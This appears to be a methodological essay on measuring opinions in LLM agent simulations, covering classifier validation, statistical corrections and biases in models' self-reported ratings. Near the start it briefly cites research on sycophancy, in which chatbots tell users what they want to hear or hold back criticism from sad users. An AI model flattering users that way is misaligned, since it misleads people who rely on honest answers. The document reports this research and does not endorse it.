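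Stratified sampling, done properly, improves the estimate without extra hand-checking. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared it with random sampling on paragraphs about wages, which are rare in a central bank's notes on its talks with firms. Over 1,000 repeated draws, the estimates from both methods averaged about 95%, the correct share of wage paragraphs that the tool found. But the spread of the estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with stratified sampling.

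Accuracy also needs to be checked separately for each topic and experimental condition. A classifier might be much less accurate on double negatives than on flat-Earth paragraphs, or less accurate on text from agents with strong confirmation bias than on text from agents without it. If a study's main finding is a difference between two conditions, the most useful check includes enough texts from each to show whether the classifier makes the same errors in both.

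### Four checks from 2026

Four recent studies of models' opinions vary widely in how they check their classifiers. Two concern sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's political position shifts when users reveal their identity or opinion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models hold back criticism from users who are sad or lonely. The other two simulate debates. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) fits classical opinion models to agents' posts, and *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coordinated agents can shift a simulated population's views.

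| Study | Texts checked | Human raters | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 100 responses from one condition | Three volunteers from the same lab | Pearson's r = 0.626 |
| Probine and colleagues | 100 messages by one model on one topic | Authors | Moderate correlation, noisier for sceptical messages |
| He and colleagues | Reddit posts by people, number not given | The dataset's annotators | κ from 0.70 to 0.94 for five models |
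| Li and colleagues | 140 responses, 70 for each of two Reddit forums | Three expert annotators | κ = 0.78 and 0.76 |

The weakest correlation with human ratings is an r of 0.626, which means that the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in those ratings. It comes from a deliberately hard test. Fu and colleagues averaged the scores of three judge models and took their sample from the condition in which those judges agreed least. The judges probably do better in the easier conditions, but no human ratings exist there to confirm it. Correlation also ignores constant errors. If the judges had placed every response two points too far to the right, r would be the same. This matters less for Fu and colleagues because they study shifts between conditions, where a constant error cancels out.

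Probine and colleagues used software that converts each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, rather than asking a language model to pick a label. The software does the same for one sentence in favour of the claim and one against it, then calculates which of the two the post resembles more. The hand-checked sample covers only Llama 3.1 agents discussing climate change, while the study also includes two other models and the topics of vaccines and gun control. Within the sample, the scores worked well for messages that people rated as strongly agreeing that humans cause climate change, and less well for sceptical ones. This noise makes it harder to measure how agents move away from their initial opinions, which is what the study is about. The researchers also tried other wordings for the two reference sentences, and the scores remained strongly correlated. This is good evidence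 that the scores are consistent, but they could still misread sceptical messages in the same way with every wording.

He and colleagues report the highest agreement, with GPT-5-mini matching the human label in 96% of cases. They used the SPINOS dataset, which contains 3,526 Reddit posts by 638 users on eight topics, according to *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026). But people wrote those posts, while agents wrote the ones that had to be classified in the simulation. Their paper later cites the same results as evidence that the agents' posts agree well with human annotation, although the check didn't include any of those posts. Agents' posts may be easier to classify than Reddit posts because they are more explicit, or harder because they contain more hedging. Checking a hundred posts from the simulation by hand would have shown which.

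The check by Li and colleagues is the most informative of the four. They published the agreement between every pair of raters, which shows variation that an average can hide. On posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, one pair of annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 and another only 0.57. The judge model, GPT-4.1, reached between 0.63 and 0.78 with the individual annotators, well within the human range. Their labels for opinions also separate "partially agree" from "neither agree nor disagree", which a single neutral category would have merged. However, they did not publish a breakdown of agreement by label and condition. One of the paper's main findings is that models often give the answer "neither" when they talk to the user directly, and the published figures don't show how accurately GPT-4.1 assigns that label.

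### Readers can agree and still be wrong about the writer

Even a perfect result in such a check would show only that the classifier reads texts the way people do, not that a text states what its writer thinks. For example, Chuang and colleagues printed a self-contradictory paragraph about global warming under +2. If the three raters and the classifier all rated it +2, it would count as a success in the table.

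Researchers can test this link directly with human writers. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, had survey answers from 1,129 people who also shared their Twitter names. Annotators read 1,372 of these people's tweets and judged whether each writer was for or against Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks or vaccines. When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. But on all four topics, they recognised almost none of the people whose survey answers were neutral.

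Part of this gap comes from the survey. Joseph and colleagues counted someone who was "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral, for example, and some people may have changed their minds between the survey and the tweet. Another part comes from what people leave out of their tweets. Many parents complained about homeschooling during lockdown while supporting the lockdown itself. Readers could easily agree that such a tweet sounds opposed to lockdown and still be wrong about the parent's view. Joseph and colleagues concluded that neither surveys nor tweets are generally the better measure.

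The 2023 check also left out self-reported ratings, so it can't show that they would have done worse. Chuang and colleagues could easily have added them by asking the agent for its own number after each of the 100 paragraphs and comparing it with the same human majority. If the agents' numbers had matched the majority 60 times, the remark in the appendix would have had solid support, at least as a claim about which number describes the paragraph better. Testing which number better predicts the agent's next post would take a different experiment.

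## Classifier errors, their effect on results, and how to correct for them

FLAN-T5-XXL's labels differed from the human majority's on 17 of the 100 paragraphs that Chuang and colleagues checked. Such errors mostly make real differences harder to detect if they are equally common in every kind of text, but they can make a study find a difference that doesn't exist if they are more common in one kind than another.

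### Where classifiers go wrong

A classifier can recognise approval or disapproval correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. This can easily happen when a wording contains a negation, and nine of the 30 wordings in the 2023 study contain "not" or "never". One is the false theory that Washington DC is not in the United States. An agent that writes "Washington is obviously in the United States" rejects this theory and should get −2, but a classifier that overlooks the "not" would return +2.

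A text can also express a strong attitude to a person or institution connected with the claim. Chuang and colleagues give one paragraph as an example of a +1 score on the theory that global warming is a hoax. The agent, playing a blue-collar worker, spends much of the paragraph complaining that governments manipulate information. A post with only those complaints would show distrust of governments, which many people who accept climate science share.

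*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found large disagreements on a related task. Eight language models relabeled economic news reports from Russian state television by whether each report attributed the news to Russian officials. Any two sets of labels, including the original human ones, differed on 29% to 66% of the reports. The human labels showed that the broadcaster linked officials to good news more than to bad news, but the labels from two models showed the opposite.

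Hedged texts cause a different problem. In the 2023 check, the classifier mislabeled three neutral paragraphs, all as "slightly negative". The paper's neutral example suggests a reason. The agent, playing a research scientist, keeps its "neutral opinion" but also values the expert consensus and is cautious about accepting the hoax theory without substantial evidence, which a reader could fairly call mild rejection.

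Refusals are worse, because the 2023 prompt had no option for them. If an agent declines to discuss the Holocaust and the classifier returns 0, the refusal is counted as a moderate opinion. A condition that provokes more refusals will then look more moderate. Adding a "no stance" option would be an easy fix.

With irony, the literal text is the opposite of what the writer means. "Sure, and the glaciers are in on it too" mocks the theory that climate change is a hoax while seeming to extend it. A stance classifier has to recognise the joke and work out what it implies about the writer's position, and the first step may be the easier one. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. For some models, labels from the humour task led to wrong statistical conclusions only 5%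 of the time, compared with over 65% for tasks on ideology and framing.

Role-play makes it unclear whose opinion a text contains. In the self-contradictory paragraph that Chuang and colleagues printed under +2, the standard scientific view and the persona's denial both appear in the first person. The classifier's prompt described the text as a statement by "a person" and did not mention that the writer might be playing a role and break character.

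The classifier may also have leanings of its own. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that irrelevant information can affect ratings, with cues about prestige shifting the labels by 12 to 13 points and changes in context shifting them by 69 to 85. A classifier with a strong view of climate science could be affected in a similar way, though these results aren't evidence of political bias. In the 2023 study, a lean towards accepted science would make ratings too low for the false wordings and too high for the true ones. Chuang and colleagues found this pattern and attributed it to the agents.

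Another common worry is that a classifier might treat text from a related model differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, grade answers to biology questions by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler measured the judges with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Gemma 4 scored 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on those of the related Gemma 3. Mistral Large, which is related to neither, showed a similar gap, scoring 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The judges' performance therefore depended heavily on which model wrote the answers, but probably not because the models were related. The results might differ for classifiers of opinions, since these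 judges graded factual answers.

Finally, the ratings depend on the prompt and the model version. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of bills in the US Congress by topic. They tried every combination of label descriptions, extra instructions and worked examples, with 1 to 1,000 titles per prompt. A little context usually improved accuracy, but adding more sometimes lowered it. On a second task, detecting emotion in survey answers, the same prompt could return different labels on different occasions, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness.

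Changing the model can matter more. Yang and Wang also rescored pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated effect on social studies writing was 0.44 with human scores, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across eight language models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) didn't give the estimate closest to the human result.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not, because of choices such as the model and prompt. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with labels from each combination of model and prompt. The conclusions differed in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human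 labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in 4%.

Some of these disagreements are less serious than they seem. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where a fresh set of human labels could easily move a result to the other side. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But high accuracy didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored about 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

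The style of the prompt had little effect on average, but researchers can still change a study's conclusion by trying several prompts and keeping the result they like. By choosing among the tested models and a handful of prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

### Errors that differ between conditions

Suppose a study compares the average opinion in two conditions, A and B. Then:

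measured difference = true difference + (average error in A − average error in B)

If the classifier rates every text 0.3 too low, the errors cancel and the measured difference between conditions A and B is correct. If it rates texts in A 0.1 too high and texts in B 0.1 too low, its average error over both conditions is zero, but the study reports a difference 0.2 larger than the real one. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out that when language models are used in place of human participants, errors that average zero overall still distort a comparison if they vary with the thing being compared.

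Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 patient records, about half from patients on a new drug. An annotator decides whether each record mentions a side effect. The drug's true effect is to raise the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without | 93.6% | 0.37 |
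| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator comes closest to the true effect. Its random errors make the two groups look more alike, which shrinks the measured effect. If the drug had no effect, the other two annotators would still find one, but this annotator would on average find none because it would make the same errors in both groups.

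Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) also show, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, that fairly accurate labels can still produce misleading results. In their simulation, 95% confidence intervals computed from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The classifier's average error can differ between conditions even if it works the same way on every text. In the 2023 table, paragraphs that people rated neutral got an average of −0.23 from the classifier, because its errors all went in the same direction. Those that people rated +2 averaged 1.89, and those rated −2 averaged −1.94. If everyone in one group is neutral and another group is split evenly between +2 and −2, both groups have a true average of 0, but the classifier's averages would be about −0.23 for the first and −0.03 for the second. This could affect the runs with the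 confirmation bias instruction, which changes how far apart the agents' opinions are.

### False spread

Equal errors in every condition can't create a difference in averages, but they can make agents that agree look as if they disagree. In the 2023 check, people gave −1 to 31 paragraphs. The classifier rated 26 of these −1, two −2, two 0 and one +1. If a run ended with all ten agents at −1, a classifier with these error rates would give an average of about −0.94, which is nearly right, and a standard deviation of about 0.50, when the true spread is zero.

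The same calculation for the other opinions gives the following results.

| Opinion that all agents hold | Classifier's average | Classifier's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| +1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| −1 | −0.94 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −1.94 | 0.24 |

The false spread is smallest at the ends of the scale, where the classifier can only err in one direction. A group's shift toward either end can therefore look like convergence. If ten agents who agreed perfectly throughout moved from +1 to +2, their measured spread would fall from about 0.75 to 0.31.

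For the false wordings, with cumulative memory and no confirmation bias, Chuang and colleagues reported an average standard deviation of 0.60. Much of that could be classifier error. If the errors are unrelated to the agents' opinions, subtracting the error variance from the reported variance gives a rough estimate of the true variance. With the error rates for −1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.50, and 0.60² − 0.50² leaves 0.11, or a true standard deviation of about 0.33. With the rates for −2, the true standard deviation would be about 0.55. On the five science topics, the agents averaged −1.70 with a reported spread of 0.27, close to what the classifier would produce if every agent held −2.

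The finding that confirmation bias keeps agents' opinions apart still holds after correcting for classifier error. Under the strong instruction, the average spread for the false wordings was 1.24, and subtracting the same classifier error as before leaves about 1.13. The correction increases the contrast with the runs without confirmation bias.

These estimates assume that the classifier's errors are independent. They may not be, because agents in one run often copy each other's phrases. If the classifier misread a shared phrase the same way ten times, the spread would stay at zero and the average would be wrong. The estimates also assume the same error rates for all topics and wordings, but some topics are surely easier to classify. For example, all ten agents got identical ratings in the global warming runs with cumulative memory and no confirmation bias.

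The counts are also small. Without the one paragraph that the classifier moved from −1 to +1, the false spread at −1 would be 0.37 instead of 0.50. The 0.50 is a long-run figure. In single groups of ten paragraphs, the false spread would average about 0.43, and about one group in six would show none.

The pooled check can't reveal this problem. Across all 100 paragraphs, the standard deviation was 1.40 for the classifier and 1.38 for the people. The real differences of opinion in the sample were so large that the false ones barely changed the total spread. To see the false differences, the researchers would have had to hand-label all ten final paragraphs from several runs.

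### Correcting an average

A hand-checked sample can do more than show how good a classifier is. It can also correct the result:

corrected average = classifier's average over all texts + average of (human rating − classifier's rating) over the hand-checked texts

In the 2023 table, the second term is +0.04, give or take 0.10. The agents' final rating averaged −0.40 over the study's 12 main combinations of wording, memory and confirmation bias. The corrected average is therefore −0.36, with a 95% interval from about −0.46 to −0.26. This assumes that the 100 paragraphs are a random sample of the final ones, which the paper doesn't establish.

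Here the correction barely changes the average, but adding the classifier's ratings to the 100 human ratings reduces the margin of error from 0.27 to 0.10, because the classifier's errors vary much less than the opinions themselves. To get the same precision with human ratings alone, the researchers would have had to label about 740 paragraphs.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method that also works for medians and regression coefficients. The version for averages is an old tool from survey research called the difference estimator. Its 95% interval is:

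corrected average ± 1.96 · √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the classifier's ratings / N)

Here n is the number of hand-checked texts and N is the number of texts with only a classifier's rating. N is usually so large that the second term hardly matters. The method requires no assumptions about how the classifier works or how accurate it is, but the hand-checked texts must be a random sample from the same pool as the rest.

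A bad classifier makes the interval wider. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) states that, with many unlabelled texts, the method gives a narrower interval than hand labels alone if the classifier's errors have a smaller variance than the true values. In the 2023 table those variances are 0.26 and 1.91, so the condition is easily met. A refined version, PPI++, gives the classifier less weight when it is less informative, so with enough data it does at least as well as hand labels alone.

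*Design-based supervised learning*, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, allows more flexible sampling. It replaces each text's rating with a corrected one:

corrected rating = predicted rating + (R / π) · (human rating − predicted rating)

R is 1 if a person rated the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for the hand-checked sample. The predicted rating comes from a model trained on the hand-checked texts to adjust the classifier's output. The researcher then analyses the corrected ratings as usual, for example by comparing two conditions.

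Individual corrected ratings can look absurd even when their average is right. Suppose the correct rating for each of 100 texts is +1, the prediction for each is −1, and a person checks one text at random, so π is 0.01. The checked text's corrected rating is −1 + 100 · 2 = 199, and the other 99 stay at −1. The average of all 100 is exactly +1.

The researcher has to know π, the chance that a text is picked for hand-checking, for every text, and it can't be zero for any of them. The researcher can check more neutral texts than others if the proportions are fixed in advance, but can't pick out texts because they look puzzling, since nobody would know each text's chance of being picked. Probine and colleagues hand-checked messages by one model on one topic, so π was zero for all their other messages and this method can't correct them.

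For yes-or-no labels, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from medical testing:

corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of texts in a category that the classifier correctly includes, and specificity is the share of texts outside it that the classifier correctly leaves out. In the 2023 table, counting both −1 and −2 as "negative", sensitivity is 45/48, or 94%, and specificity is 47/52, or 90%. If the classifier labeled 10% of a new set of texts negative, the corrected share would be about 0.5%, because it would label nearly 10% negative even if none of them were.

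The denominator in this formula is Youden's J, so a weak classifier makes the correction unstable. Using the same error rates for every model in a comparison can also make the results worse. On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the two judges' raw grades put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased those deficits to 21.8 and 33.0 points. With separate hand-checked answers for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but exaggerated its lead to around 14 points.

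Chuang and colleagues also compared agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, but their single table doesn't show whether FLAN-T5-XXL classified text from all three models equally well.

Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and a similar correction method sharply reduced false positives, but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between the two kinds of error on average. This is consistent with the theory, since a classifier's labels help only if they are good enough for the task. Researchers should therefore compare the corrected interval with the one from the human labels alone before deciding that the classifier has helped.

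All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they can't remove errors that people make too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using at least three imperfect labels for each text instead of trusted labels. That could save a lot of work, but if three classifiers all miss the same "not", any method that relies on comparing their labels would have difficulty detecting the error.

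### Could the classifier explain the 2023 results?

The agents in the 2023 study rejected false claims (−1.33) more strongly than they endorsed true ones (0.52). Chuang and colleagues ruled out classifier bias as the reason, and the overall bias in their table is about ten times too small to explain the difference. But they didn't report the bias separately for the true and false wordings, and errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the overall figure.

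Classifier errors that differ between the two framings don't matter much for this imbalance. Suppose half the sample came from each framing, and the classifier rated texts 0.3 too high for false wordings and 0.3 too low for true ones. The pooled check would show no bias. Correcting these errors would change the averages to −1.63 and 0.82, but the difference in strength would still be 0.81. Only the sum of the two errors affects this difference, and a pooled check with equal halves measures that sum. Even at the unfavourable end of its confidence interval, the classifier's bias would explain only about a third of the imbalance.

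The results by subject area also support the authors. On the five common-sense topics, the agents averaged −1.16 for the false wordings and 1.18 for the true ones, so there was almost no imbalance. A classifier that rated everything too low should have produced an imbalance there too. The imbalance came from science (−1.70 and 0.60) and history (−1.12 and 0.22), although these averages are imprecise because each area had only five topics. The mean of the three averages for true wordings is 0.67, not the reported 0.52, so at least one of the printed figures is wrong.

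This also weakens the authors' suggested explanation, that developers train models to refute false statements more than to endorse true ones. If so, the agents should have agreed only weakly that bicycles usually have two wheels.

The missing breakdown matters more for the study's main result, the gap of 1.85 between the two framings. A classifier that leaned towards accepted science would widen this gap without showing any pooled bias. The table limits the size of this effect, because the classifier's ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 0.20 steps in either direction. If each framing supplied half the sample, the average errors in the two framings can't add up to more than 0.40, so at least 1.45 of the gap would remain. Allowing for sampling error lowers that to about 1.3.

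So the agents did lean towards the truth in what they wrote, unless the 100 paragraphs were very unlike the rest. The researchers could have reduced the remaining uncertainty by splitting their existing ratings by framing. Each framing would have had about 50 ratings, enough to measure the classifier's bias in that framing to within about 0.14.

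## How a self-reported rating is produced and what distorts it

Asking a language model for a rating avoids classifier errors but introduces others, many of which come from how the model turns a question into a number.

### From a question to a digit

The model receives a prompt with the statement, the question and the allowed answers, and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Ye and colleagues explain that the software can either draw a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). Researchers with access to the probabilities can also read them directly.

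Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 5% to +2, 45% to +1, 40% to 0 and 10% to −1. Greedy decoding returns +1 every time. The probability-weighted average, which Brockers and colleagues used, is 0.45. Twenty sampled answers would average about the same, with a standard error of 0.17. If a small change in the prompt swapped the probabilities of +1 and 0, the greedy answer would fall by a whole point but the weighted average by only 0.05. The weighted average is therefore better for tracking small changes, although it is 0 both for a model that always answers 0 and for one that splits evenly between +2 and −2.

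Sampling ratings repeatedly and reading off their probabilities give nearly the same result when the model answers with the number immediately. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, 300 questions about their own habits, 30 times each. Seven of the models exposed their probabilities, and for these the sampled averages correlated with the probability-weighted ones at 0.999.

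### When the first token is not the answer

Many studies use only the first token's probabilities. This made sense for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often uninterpretable, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out. But chat models may start with "Sure" or a refusal, and then the most probable option letter for the first token can differ from the answer that follows.

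In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared models' first-token probabilities with their written answers to 414 survey questions about public issues. The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all of it. When an example in the prompt ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

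Restricting the model to valid options hides refusals. For example, a model might give 90% of its probability to the first word of a refusal, 7% to "2" and 3% to "1". The software rescales the remaining 10%, so the model appears to hold a strong opinion, with an average rating of 1.7.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a fixed answer from ten open models. The models had to predict how described people in the US and Germany had answered political surveys, rather than report their own opinions, but the technical problem is the same. The researchers presented the options in four versions, with and without index letters and in the original and reversed order, and calculated how well the four answers agreed. The table gives this agreement for the larger models (32 to 70 billion parameters) as Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for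 more than two sets of answers.

| How the answer was obtained | Agreement across the four versions |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after the prefix "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First-token probabilities, valid options only | 0.53 |
| Model states a probability for each option | 0.60 |
| Model reasons, then chooses a valid option | 0.69 |
| Model chooses a valid option | 0.74 |
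| Model answers freely, then classifies its own answer | 0.76 |

Much of the instability in older studies may therefore come from the first-token method rather than from self-reports in general. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method got above 0.34.

Letting the model reason first did not consistently bring its predictions closer to the human answers. It also makes the probabilities depend on the reasoning the model has just written. After writing three sentences in favour of a claim, a model may give +1 a probability of 99%, but on a second attempt it might reason differently and end at −1. With a reasoning model, the researcher therefore has to sample several complete answers to see how much they vary.

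### Order and labels

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had models answer as members of demographic groups and reversed the answer scale for half of the samples. The models favoured options later in the list, so the average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be 0.8 points on a scale from −2 to +2, more than the average of 0.52 that Chuang and colleagues reported for true claims. The study kept both orders in its final data so that the effect would roughly cancel out.

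The effect isn't always this large. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options changed some of the detailed results, but the study's summary measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584.

Researchers disagree about whether models prefer answers in certain positions or answers with certain labels, such as the letter A. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the conflicting evidence. In one experiment it cites, by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 picked the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and they removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

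Reversing a numerical scale so that it runs from +2 down to −2 changes the positions of the values, but "+2" still means strong agreement. If a model tends to choose the digit 2 regardless of its meaning, reversing the list won't help, and the researcher also has to change which number stands for which answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can reverse the options, replace the labels, remove the "don't know" option and paraphrase the question.

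### Wording

An early study of wording effects, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to affect people's answers, such as a missing middle option. Others differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. All nine models changed their answers significantly in response to the typos or scrambled letters.

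Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tested models for this sensitivity. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries and wrote three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite for each. They also swapped the order of the answers and sampled every prompt 30 times. A statement counted as evidence of a model's political position only if the model's answers passed all the tests. Larger models passed more often.

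The models in both studies are now old, but wording still affects newer ones. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between pairs of items and found that rewording the instructions with almost no change in meaning could strengthen or weaken biases such as a preference for the first item, usually for no obvious reason.

Changing the type of question can matter even more. Contreras asked models about the same habits in two ways, using statements to rate and short scenarios with four possible reactions. When he repeated the same questions, the models' scores on each trait were almost identical (correlations of at least 0.965). But the models' ranking by ratings was unrelated to their ranking by scenario answers (average correlation of −0.07).

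### Agreeing with the question

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five language models for this tendency on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun compared a neutral question, which offered two options such as "valid" and "void", with versions that asked whether the model agreed, or whether it disagreed, that the clause was valid. Braun concluded that, in English, the models were instead biased towards answering "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

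The published counts support a different reading. A consistent model that answers "yes" to "Do you agree?" should answer "no" to "Do you disagree?", so exactly half of its answers across the two versions should be "yes". Adding up Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions gives the following results.

| Model | "Yes, I agree" | "Yes, I disagree" | Share of "yes" over both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
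| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often, as people tend to do, after all. Braun compared the number of "no" answers in the "disagree" version with the number of times the model chose the *second* option in the neutral version, although a "no" in the "disagree" version corresponds to the first option. The neutral version also always named the same option first, so a preference for the first option could explain why the models seemed to choose it less often in the other versions.

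This reading fits the results of Brockers and colleagues, who found a strong tendency to agree in Llama-3.1-8B and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. It has limits, since a model may misread the awkward question "Do you disagree?" and Braun tried only one prompt per version. But it shows why researchers should measure an agreement effect with opposite questions, not by comparing a yes/no question with a choice between two options.

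### Middle answers and refusals

In a self-reported rating, as in a classifier's, a 0 can reflect a refusal rather than a neutral opinion. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, argue that a scale needs an explicit option not to answer, even if it has a middle option. They first modelled how often each model avoided a question, then estimated the political lean of the remaining answers. Standard versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3.2 model often avoided the question, and on a forced scale those non-answers would have been recorded as opinions.

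Refusal rates depend on the model and the subject. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused 51.4% of the survey questions. None of the 25 models that Contreras tested refused more than 0.1% of the time, but his questions were about habits such as adding disclaimers, not abortion or immigration.

A model may also pick a middle value because the prompt gives it little information to base a rating on. Such an answer is harder to detect than a refusal, and it complicates the evidence on the next distortion.

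### Looking good on a questionnaire

People often describe themselves as healthier or more agreeable than they are, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality test in batches of different sizes (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, 2024). When GPT-4 was given 20 items at once instead of one, its scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Given five items, it identified them as part of a personality test more than 90% of the time. Paraphrasing the items barely changed the shift in scores, but reversing them all roughly halved it.

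*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) tested the same idea with four health questionnaires and four models from 2024, each playing a random member of the public. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the model gave healthier answers when it saw the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But on the alcohol questionnaire, the same model reported more drinking when it saw all the questions.

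The answers to single questions look strange, so they may not be the honest ones. When they saw one question at a time, all four models reported moderate to severe anxiety and depression, far above the averages for real people. Seeing the whole questionnaire usually brought their scores closer to human averages. Likewise, GPT-4's single-item personality scores were mostly near the middle of the scale. Part of the shift in both studies may be a move away from default middle answers. O'Malley notes that this explanation can't account for the alcohol results, where some models started near the bottom of the scale and others well above the middle.

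Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, avoided the problem by keeping the questions the same and changing only the instructions. Nine models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, played 50 personas with known personalities. They answered as each persona twice, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make a very good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the answers shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead chose which of two about equally flattering statements fitted better, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, although the answers matched the assigned personalities somewhat less well.

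This experiment shows how easily ratings shift when a model is told to look good, but not how much they shift without that instruction. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Models described themselves in more desirable terms after the training that makes them follow instructions than before it. Across 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores.

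All of these studies measured personality or health. For opinions, the desirable answer depends on the topic and the audience. On climate change, it probably coincides with the scientific consensus, so a model that recognises a survey question might appear more committed to the science than it does elsewhere.

### Ratings inside a simulation

If a rating question and its answer stay in an agent's memory, every later prompt in the simulation contains a line such as "My opinion: +1". The agent may then repeat +1 because it matches its earlier answer, and its opinion will look more stable than it would have been without the measurement.

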